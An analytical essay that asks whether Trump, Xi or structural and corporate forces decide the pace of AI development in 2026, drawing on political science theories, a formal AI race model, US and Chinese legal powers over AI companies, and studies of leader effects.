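In September 2026 the heads of four leading AI companies said that AI development should slow down. Trump told reporters that the US "is not going to be putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Both the executives and the president described the problem that whoever slows down alone loses ground to someone else. If they are right, even people with great formal power have little choice about how fast AI develops.

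Political scientists have two explanations for why a national leader may not control a key decision. The leader may depend on government organisations with their own habits and interests, or rivalry with another country may push any leader towards the same decision.

### Allison's three models

Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) is a study of the Cuban missile crisis that explains the same events in three ways:

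- Single actor: the government behaves like one person who has goals, compares the options and picks the best. On this account, Kennedy chose a blockade because it showed resolve without starting a war.
- Organisational routine: the government is a collection of organisations, and each does what it has practised. Soviet crews laid out the missile sites in Cuba much as they did at home, with little camouflage, and this helped American analysts to recognise them. Nobody in Moscow who wanted secrecy would have planned it that way.
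- Bargaining: officials with different jobs want different things, and the outcome may be a compromise that none of them would have chosen alone. In 1962 the military chiefs wanted air strikes, while the ambassador to the United Nations suggested trading away American missiles in Turkey.

The leader-centred view depends on something close to the single-actor model, with the president or Xi as the actor. But the Commerce Department's ban on Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 fits the routine model better. By Anthropic's account, the worry was a flaw in one model's safeguards. An American could have exploited the same flaw, but the department barred only foreigners. The government had no agency that licensed AI models, but it had one with long experience of keeping technology from foreigners, so it used that agency's existing procedures.

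There is also bargaining among Trump's officials, who disagree about what winning the race would mean. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed the belief that AGI is close as a harmful distraction, and considers it all but disproved. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, said that America wins if the world runs on American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that it would all be over if China got superintelligence first, as Sheehan recounts in an interview for Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*. An official who wants foreign customers will give the president the opposite advice from one who fears a decisive weapon. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China while declaring a race. That would be odd for a single actor,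 but it is normal for a group of officials who each win some of the arguments.

Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, objected in 1972 that presidents appoint these officials, decide which of them to listen to, and can overrule them. The missile crisis partly supports him. Kennedy secretly promised to remove the American missiles from Turkey, and most of his advisers did not know. But he had worked on little else for nearly two weeks. A president could give AI the same attention during a crisis or a summit, but could hardly keep it up for the years that an agreement to slow down would have to last. Routines would matter more over those years, because agencies would have to carry out inspections and enforce the agreement.

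### Fragmented authority in China

In *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of energy projects such as the Three Gorges dam, Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg found that a large project needed the consent of many government offices, any of which could delay it. Ministries and provinces often had the same rank, and a body could not give binding orders to another of equal rank. Political scientists call this fragmented authoritarianism, a system in which the state permits no organised opposition but its authority is split among many offices.

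The theory is about authority below the top. In it, a paramount leader can settle any question he takes up, but he can take up only a few, and officials bargain over the rest.

Scholars disagree about whether power in China is still fragmented. Xi has moved decisions from government ministries to party commissions. He removed the presidency's term limits in 2018, and his long anti-corruption campaign makes open resistance dangerous. Those who think fragmentation survived reply that the commissions still rely on ministries for information and drafting. They can also point to surprise moves by individual agencies. In December 2023 the video game regulator published draft limits on players' spending, and Tencent and NetEase lost tens of billions of dollars in market value in a day. About a month later the draft disappeared from the regulator's website.

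The 2023 rules on generative AI also look like the product of bargaining. The Cyberspace Administration's first draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. Three months later, it issued the final rules jointly with six other bodies, including the economic planning agency and the science ministry. The final rules only required companies to take effective steps to improve their data, and they no longer covered research that a company did not offer to the public. Xi may have approved the changes, but bargaining among seven agencies with different responsibilities is enough to explain them.

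Johnson's (2025) chronology in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* has a gap of more than six years between Xi's two major interventions, and much of the activity in that gap was local. The city of Beijing helped to found an institute for general AI in 2020, Inner Mongolia held a competition that drew over 120 companies, and Anhui province offered subsidies to winning projects that settled there. Johnson nonetheless argues for central control. He describes technology planning as increasingly centralised, in an account that runs from Xi's Politburo session on AI in October 2018 to a national plan in August 2025.

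These projects did not all follow one plan either. Xi gave the instruction to pursue breakthroughs, but other people chose what to build. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) identifies two large blocs of state-funded AGI researchers. One, led by an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, builds large models meant to keep developing in the real world. The other, centred on Peking and Tsinghua universities and the Beijing institute, wants AI to learn inside a simulated society. Both have set up in the same development zone in Wuhan.

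*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) uses the phrase "managed pluralism", which fits this evidence better than command or fragmentation. Open models are a current example. Xi praised open source at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, and the heads of Chinese labs said that nobody in government was pressing them to close their models. Yet Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes news reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on its most advanced models. Outsiders cannot tell whether some officials were working against Xi's stated policy or Xi was reconsidering it.

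Xi probably has a stronger veto than Trump, since no court or company could openly defy him. His power to initiate policy is harder to judge, because a general instruction from him can produce a dozen different programmes.

### Waltz and the pressure of rivalry

Kenneth Waltz thought the broad pattern of world politics could be explained without most of this detail. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979) he started from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them or enforce their promises, so each must look after itself. States that fail to do so fall behind or endanger themselves, and the others copy whatever made their rivals strong. Very different governments therefore end up behaving alike, much as competing firms charge similar prices whoever owns them.

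Thompson often hears a version of this argument about AI: America must slow down before it loses control of AI, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The argument doesn't depend on who is president, and people in Beijing could reason the same way about America.

Rivalry may even undo a choice that both leaders have made, such as Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) expects armies to give up human confirmation because it is slow. Ukraine insists that a person confirms each drone strike, but confirmation is impossible when jamming cuts the link to the operator. Späth reports that in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck about 13,000 targets in 38 days with the help of an AI targeting system. That is more than 340 a day, which leaves little time to check each one. Even if both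 presidents have promised to keep humans involved, a commander who insists on careful review may lose to one who doesn't.

Waltz wrote that structures "shape and shove", but he did not think they settle everything, and he did not claim to predict particular foreign policies. The end of the Cold War is a hard case for his theory. Mikhail Gorbachev faced the same rival as his predecessors but made concessions they had refused. Waltz's defenders answer that the Soviet economy could no longer support the contest, so any leader would have had to retreat eventually. Even if that is true, another leader might have held out for ten more years, which is a very long time in AI.

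The strength of the pressure to race is also in doubt. Sheehan told Thompson that the two countries do face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to race even though both would be better off if neither did. But he doubts that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", and says nuclear security experts find the idea hard to accept. If a country can survive coming second, its leader has more freedom to be careful.

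### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model the structural argument mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

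A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds the rival winning. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The view at e = 1 is close to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which Rendall and colleagues quote from a paper on superintelligence and strategy.

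Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, and that one leads by D. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing. How safe that is depends on what the trailing team would do:

- It could undercut the leader. To win, it must reduce its safety to just below s − D, where s is the leader's safety. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of almost s − D, so undercutting is worth about s − D.
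- It could let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, and the trailing team then gets 1 − e, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e).

The trailing team therefore stays behind as long as

s − D ≤ s(1 − e).

The right-hand side equals s − se, so the condition simplifies to se ≤ D, or s ≤ D/e. The leader picks the highest safety that satisfies it, which is D/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for teams that know each other's capabilities.

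With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75 percent. At that safety level, the trailing team gets a payoff of 0.05 whether it undercuts the leader on safety or stays behind, so it has nothing to gain from taking more risk. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.5 instead, the trailing team could get almost 0.3 by undercutting and only 0.1 by staying behind, so it would undercut and win. But if enmity falls by half, to 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.5 without being undercut, and the chance of disaster drops to 50 percent.

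The paper also covers more teams and different amounts of information. It draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A low μ means that taking risks helps a team more than skill does. With μ = 0.6 and e = 0.8, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 62.5% | 85% |
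| Only its own capability | 78% | 88% |
| Everyone's capability | 75% | 87.5% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because they shrink the leader's lead. When everyone's capability is public, the average lead is 0.2 with two teams and 0.1 with five. The one exception Armstrong and colleagues found is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough. Extra teams then reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks to catch up.

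Surprisingly, the race is always safest when no team knows anyone's capability, because a team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions. This finding is only about knowledge of capability, so it does not mean that teams should hide their safety precautions.

The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that there is one race with one winner and that every precaution slows a team down. It also treats each team as a single actor, the assumption Allison questioned. But it shows how careful people who know the danger can still end up taking most of the risk.

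### What leaders can still change

Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as fixed during the race, but say people can work to reduce it beforehand. They suggest building trust between nations, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. National leaders are well placed to do several of these. Even if rivalry keeps a president from choosing a safety level of 1, the president may still be able to choose policies that lower enmity.

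The derivation also suggests that the trailing team's enmity matters most. The paper gives every team the same e, but the e in the condition above belongs to the trailing team, because that team decides whether to undercut. If the United States leads, its safety depends on how much China would mind an American victory. An American president could reduce China's enmity by credibly promising to share the benefits, or increase it by announcing that whoever wins AI wins everything.

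A leader can also try to lengthen the lead. Rendall and colleagues discuss Aschenbrenner's argument that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety. In the model, a longer lead does increase safety if enmity stays the same. But if a policy raises the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and frightens the rival enough to raise enmity from 0.6 to 0.9, safety stays at one third. Leads in AI may also be too short to use this way. Gilad Abiri notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

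Trump's behaviour is some evidence that rivalry leaves room for choice. In September he said he would rather not cooperate with China on AI, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." On 20 November, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). The rivalry had hardly changed in those eight weeks, so it cannot explain the change in what he said. It may still explain what he does, since neither government has published much detail about the guardrails.

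### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The structural argument assumes that both the United States and China are racing. If China is not trying to build superintelligence first, an American leader who refuses to slow down because of China is responding to a belief about China rather than to an actual race.

The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) takes the sceptics' side. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve many industries, and that AGI is not their goal. Sceptics also point to the $650 billion that four American companies plan to spend on AI in 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, which describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and robotics instead.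 Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, which a serious state project would need to do.

Hannas and colleagues, by contrast, think that DeepSeek's success confirmed a race to AGI and that the national government shares the goal of reaching it. Johnson cites Xi's call in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. In *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game' China cannot afford to lose*, Zhou (2026) reports an academic's warning that China risks declining in power unless it overhauls how it innovates.

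Part of the disagreement is about translation. Transformer points out that the Chinese term Johnson renders as AGI can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and a provincial competition for general-purpose AI is much less alarming than one for AGI. Johnson also says the national "AI+" plan of August 2025 sets targets linked to AGI, while Transformer says the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Johnson himself describes much of the plan's content as "AGI-adjacent", so his conclusion depends heavily on inference. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI, but only promises to explore ways of developing it.

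ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* distinguishes between policymakers, labs and investors, and the evidence about labs has changed most. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript from May 2026 shows that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was committed to building AGI. Jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers trying to catch up on self-improving AI, though ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* says current assessments put China "not close" to it. Jacquesthibs' impression is that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

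Chinese labs are probably racing towards AGI with less compute than their rivals, but the evidence that Xi is racing towards superintelligence is weak. The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned in November that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, though it did not call for a slowdown. An American president therefore has more freedom than is usually argued, but not complete freedom, because a determined group of Chinese companies could catch up even if Xi never decided to race.

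### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some writers think American fears of an AI race with China are helping to produce one. Transformer traces those fears to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. American companies soon found the threat useful. That year, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill on AI safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead.

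Such talk can affect decisions in China. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of America's new AI plan, which declares a race for global dominance, made it harder to argue for safety guardrails in China. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Within weeks, the analyst Mei Yang's *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* ("From artificial intelligence to super intelligence", 2026) presented the new name as part of America's effort to turn AI into a project of strategic competition. Rendall and colleagues fear that China will feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that America already is.

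It is hard to show that talk alone has this effect. DeepSeek made AGI its aim when it started in 2023, and Chinese labs have good commercial reasons to copy methods that work in California. American chip controls have probably shaped Beijing's view of the contest more than any speech. Still, race talk can plausibly raise enmity, and it is one of the few things in the model that a leader can change quickly. Trump can stop calling AI a race, though he cannot keep American companies from citing the threat of China when they ask for money and fewer rules.

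## Whether governments can stop their own AI companies

In September 2026 Trump boasted of "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. If he has that power, he could keep a promise to Xi to slow AI development even if American companies objected. Otherwise he would need their cooperation. Those who think national leaders control the key decisions and those who think companies do disagree most on this point. Whether a government can stop its companies depends partly on what it wants to stop, because a law that covers releasing a model may not cover training it or using it inside the company.

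### What American law allows

Congress has not passed a law that lets the president halt AI development, so a president who wanted to halt it would have to use a law written for another purpose.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate scarce materials and require companies to fill defence orders first. The law is meant to support production, so using it to stop production is awkward. A president could perhaps deny a training run the AI chips or data centres it needs by allocating them to defence work. To control a civilian market in this way, the president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption.

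The act also lets the government demand information. In October 2023 Biden used it to make companies report any training run above 10²⁶ calculations, more than any known model had used at the time. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, which left companies with no general federal duty to report that they are training a frontier model. Another part of the act can protect companies from antitrust suits when they cooperate under a government-sponsored agreement for national defence. This protection might help companies that want to slow down together, but it cannot force them to.

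The US president's emergency economic powers apply mostly to foreign interests. Under a 1977 law, a president who declares an emergency over a threat from abroad can block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. This could cut off a company's foreign customers or investors, but it hardly applies to a model an American company trains at home with American money. The law also exempts informational materials, and judges cited that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the law does not authorise tariffs, which suggests the court would be wary of other inventive uses.

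Export law is the tool that has stopped a release. It treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so it can affect a company that ships nothing abroad. The government did not publish its June 2026 order against Anthropic, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says it was most likely based on the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018. That act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company, by letter, that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but the Anthropic order barred every foreigner in the world from a product, which was unprecedented.

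An export order can also disrupt training. The June ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, DW reports, and AI companies employ many researchers from abroad. But the order did not tell American staff to stop training, and they could have continued. Export law can also do little about open weights that are already public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls then work only at certain chokepoints.

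Companies have few ways to fight an export order, because Congress exempted most such decisions from the usual court review of agencies. They could still argue that the order violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not require a licence to publish encryption source code, though it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech.

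Procurement law is a weaker tool for stopping an AI company. Agencies can refuse to buy a product and can forbid contractors to use it on government work. This costs the company money, but it can still train models and sell them to everyone else.

Only a new statute could give the government a clear power to stop a training run, for example by requiring a licence above a certain amount of compute. A president can push for such a statute but cannot pass it. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that courts would quickly block mandatory licensing that had no plausible basis in statute. Members of Congress have introduced a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI has also proposed a law that would turn state AI safety laws such as California's into federal law, stop states from adding their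 own, and strengthen the federal centre that tests frontier models.

A president might also act without legal authority before the courts can intervene. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in June. An unlawful order to close a data centre might therefore stay in force for weeks, which could be long enough in an emergency, but it could not sustain an agreement with China that has to last for years.

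### The order of June 2026

The administration called off its first attempt to issue its main policy on frontier models. On 20 May 2026 the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an executive order the next day. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former AI czar, had phoned Trump that morning to pass on the industry's fear that voluntary reviews would become a licensing requirement. Trump told reporters that he did not want to do anything that would get in the way of America's lead.

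Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that cut the government's time with a new model before its release from up to 90 days in the draft to up to 30. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, decides which models are covered, using a secret test of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government early access and help it choose "trusted partners" who get the model before everyone else. The order gives officials no power to block a release and expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

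The order left the details to a framework that agencies would write with the companies. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had been allowed to read it.

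### Is it a licensing system in practice?

In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes the Trump administration's control over AI releases as a de facto licensing system. He had given his reasons in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licences, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's new models offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Altman told users that this was "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Conner thinks every company now understands what may happen if it refuses a government request.

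OpenAI's behaviour supports this only in part. By 5 June, a week before the ban on Anthropic's models, the company had said it would comply with the order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Fear of a similar ban therefore cannot explain why OpenAI agreed to reviews. It may explain why OpenAI then accepted a restricted launch, which it had not planned and did not want as the "long-term default", according to RANE (2026).

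Large companies may also have selfish reasons to cooperate. The Just Security article on the chokepoint state suggests that leading developers could use the process to become the government's trusted partners and keep smaller competitors out. If so, a company's compliance does not prove that the government could have forced it to comply.

The ban on Anthropic is weak evidence that the government punishes companies for skipping a review, because Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, before the framework existed. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the ban followed warnings from Amazon and other companies that users could get around the models' safeguards. But the ban ended in a way that looked very much like licensing. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards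 are in place" for certain partners to use Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). More than 100 American institutions could then use it.

"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of how the most capable American models reached the public in the summer of 2026. It is unclear whether the arrangement would hold if a developer refused to comply, because no leading developer is known to have launched a model after officials asked it to wait. It also delayed OpenAI by only 12 days, from the limited launch to approval. The system covers only the release of models, not training or internal use.

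Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the arrangement differently in an interview with Axios, saying that the reviews were voluntary but that the administration reserved the right to intervene if a lab pressed ahead despite safety concerns (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He put the responsibility on "the people at the labs". When the interviewer raised executives' warnings that they could lose control of their models, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down."

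Bessent claimed a veto for emergencies and left any general slowdown to the companies. But their chief executives had said three weeks earlier that they needed the government's help to slow down together. Each side could therefore wait for the other, and development would continue at full speed even if both wanted it to slow.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is an example of an American AI company refusing a direct government demand. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new wording. Amodei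 refused two days later.

Pentagon officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic's cooperation, or to label the company a supply chain risk. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger. The Pentagon chose the label, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department at most 180 days to remove the company's products.

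Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on 27 August. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

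In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as intended, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic said it had no remote switch for turning Claude off. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not use old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion, and warned that any company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying and being called a security threat.

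Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic was limited. MeriTalk reported after an early ruling in the spring that defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and that other agencies could still work with the company. Anthropic kept its two restrictions despite the penalty and continued to build stronger models, launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

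But the military still had access to AI after Anthropic refused, because OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work almost at once. A government that wants a capability can often go to another supplier, so a single company's veto over military use is weak unless its model is much better than its rivals' or those rivals also refuse.

### What Beijing can stop

Chinese AI companies have less protection from their government. A public chatbot in China needs approval from the Cyberspace Administration, which had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025. Companies must first test their models, and a 2024 technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of harmless ones. The first risk the standard lists is inciting people to overthrow the socialist system.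 Regulators can therefore block a model's release to the Chinese public, but the tests mostly cover content, and companies don't need to register models they use only for research.

The Communist Party also has influence inside companies. Private firms with at least three party members are supposed to have a party cell, and most large technology companies have a party committee. State investors have taken stakes of about 1 percent, often called golden shares, in some technology businesses. In 2021 a state investor took such a stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats. These arrangements let officials learn about a company's plans early and object in private. How often officials object is hard to know, because a successful private objection leaves no public record.

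The best evidence of Beijing's power is its campaign against technology firms in 2020 and 2021. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Days later the regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, his payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. The share sale, worth at least $34 billion, would have been the largest in history. Chinese officials told The Wall Street Journal that Xi had made the decision personally. In April 2021 Alibaba received an antitrust fine of about $2.8 billion. That July, regulators ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi, days after it had listed in New York. The same month, the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, which destroyed most of the tutoring industry.

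No Chinese company beat its government in court, as Anthropic did in San Francisco. But the campaign wiped out more than $1 trillion of market value and frightened investors, and from 2022 officials began promising support for private firms. Xi even invited Ma to the meeting with entrepreneurs that DeepSeek's founder attended in February 2025. Xi can evidently stop a powerful company, but he would probably hesitate to stop the ones he relies on to catch up with America.

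### The limits of Beijing's power

Beijing can prevent the next release of an open-weight model, but it cannot recall those that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others have already published. Those models would stay in use even if it closed the companies. Bessent told Axios that Chinese officials had not realised how powerful these models were. He estimated that the models were 80 or 90 percent as powerful as American ones, and said that anyone could import them without guardrails.

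Local governments are another problem, because their officials want growth and compete to attract AI companies. In July 2025 Xi questioned whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. A local government that has paid for a data centre has a reason to keep it in use even if Beijing disagrees.

An order from Beijing does not guarantee that computers in the provinces will be switched off. In 2021 Beijing cracked down on Bitcoin mining, which, like AI training, takes buildings full of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell to zero that July, but was back at about a fifth by January 2022 as miners worked in secret. Frontier AI training would be harder to hide because it needs far more chips working closely together.

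The government also depends on people it does not employ. DeepSeek's researchers, for example, know things about training models that officials don't. The government can forbid them to work on something or make it hard for them to leave the country, but it cannot force them to come up with good ideas. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but that the training kept failing and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's.

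### Who has the veto and who has the initiative

The American government has a strong veto over the release of closed models, at least for a few weeks, and a weak one over training. It has little power to direct the companies. It can offer money and contracts, but it could not make Anthropic accept new terms, and no law lets it impose a general slowdown. Trump's share of this power is harder to measure. Lutnick signed the letter that let Mythos 5 return, and judges decided whether Hegseth's label could stand. But Trump clearly controlled the order of 2 June, because he cancelled the first version within hours and signed a weaker one.

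The Chinese government can stop its AI companies from training models as well as releasing them, because officials can act without waiting for a new law. The main exceptions are models that are already public and computers that local officials help to hide. The Chinese government can also do more than the US government to initiate AI development, through state funding and pressure on companies, but private developers still produce most of the leading models.

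A slowdown mostly requires leaders to be able to stop companies from doing things. Trump's weak power to stop training would therefore be a serious problem for an agreement, while Xi's difficulty in ordering breakthroughs would matter little. Before Xi could rely on an American promise to limit large training runs, Congress would have to pass a law or the companies would have to agree to the limits.

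## Whether a different leader would have chosen differently

Trump may be able to veto the release of an AI model, but Kamala Harris might have vetoed the same models if she had won the 2024 election.

Researchers cannot rerun a decision with a different leader in charge. James Fearon's *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991) distinguishes two substitutes. Researchers can compare actual cases, such as many countries that lost a leader, or argue about what would have happened in a single case if one thing had been different.

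### Why a change of leader proves little

Policy often changes when a new leader arrives, but the events that brought the leader to power may also have caused the policy change. Voters who have become afraid of a rival country may elect a hawk, who then spends more on weapons. The previous leader might have responded to the same fear in the same way. The encyclopedia entry *National Leadership and Economic Growth* notes that coups are rarer when growth is good and that US presidents are less likely to win re-election during a recession. So if growth improves under a new president, the economy may just be recovering from the slump that removed the old one.

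Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office, because the timing of a heart attack or a plane crash has little to do with the economy. Of the 1,108 leaders they listed from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 died in office. They studied 57 of these deaths, leaving out 28 assassinations, since killers may be responding to conditions in the country, and 20 other deaths for which they could not estimate a change in economic growth.

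For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after. Growth rates vary anyway, so they checked whether the changes were larger than those countries usually experience, and found that the variance was about 31 percent higher than normal. Some countries did better after the death and others did worse, so the average change was close to zero. They estimated from the extra variation that a leader who is better than about five in six others adds at least 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, compared with an average leader. When they repeated the test using dates five and six years before the deaths, they found nothing unusual.

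The effect came from autocracies. Among the 29 autocrats the estimate was 2.1 points, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders made no detectable difference. The effect was strong among the 9 autocrats without political parties and absent among the 15 with them, though both groups are small. China is hard to interpret because it has a ruling party but is also one of the most dramatic cases. Its growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 percent after his death.

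Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, reached nearly the same estimate without using deaths. They measured how well a leader's identity explains a country's growth, then shuffled the order of each country's leaders 1,000 times and measured again. Only three of the shuffled orders fitted better than the real one. They too found little evidence of an effect in democracies, but pointed out that this does not mean democratic leaders are powerless, because elections may keep producing similar people.

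Researchers disagree even about whether leaders matter more in autocracies than in democracies. Easterly and Pennings found, according to Berry and Fowler, that leaders account for at least as much variation in democracies. They also found, in *Leader Value Added* (2020), that few individual leaders have a statistically significant effect on growth. So the data may show that leaders matter in general but not whether a particular president does.

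Berry and Fowler ran the same test on the chief executives of large American companies and found little evidence that they affect their firms' performance. This weakens the case that the key decisions depend on Altman and Amodei rather than on Trump and Xi. However, the test covered measures such as cash flow and return on assets, and a chief executive could release a dangerous model without changing those.

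### Assassinations and war

Economic growth is very different from arms policy. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2007) examines how assassination attempts affect political institutions and war, using 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. In 251 of them the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb, and 59 leaders died. Whether such an attack succeeds is largely luck. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off that would probably have killed him. He left early because bad weather had forced him to take a train instead of flying.

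Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an assassin killed an autocrat than after a failed attempt, and the difference was still there ten years later. Killing a democratic leader did not change the country's institutions. Some of the difference may come from the failed attempts, because an autocrat who survives one may crack down. The killing itself is also a shock to the country, so the change of leader may not explain the whole effect.

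The results on war are closer to the question about AI, and they support the leader-centred view less. Killing a leader did not affect whether a new war began, and natural deaths in the earlier study did not change the level of conflict. Wars are rare enough that both studies could have missed a real effect. After a successful assassination, small conflicts tended to intensify, and there was weak evidence that large wars ended sooner.

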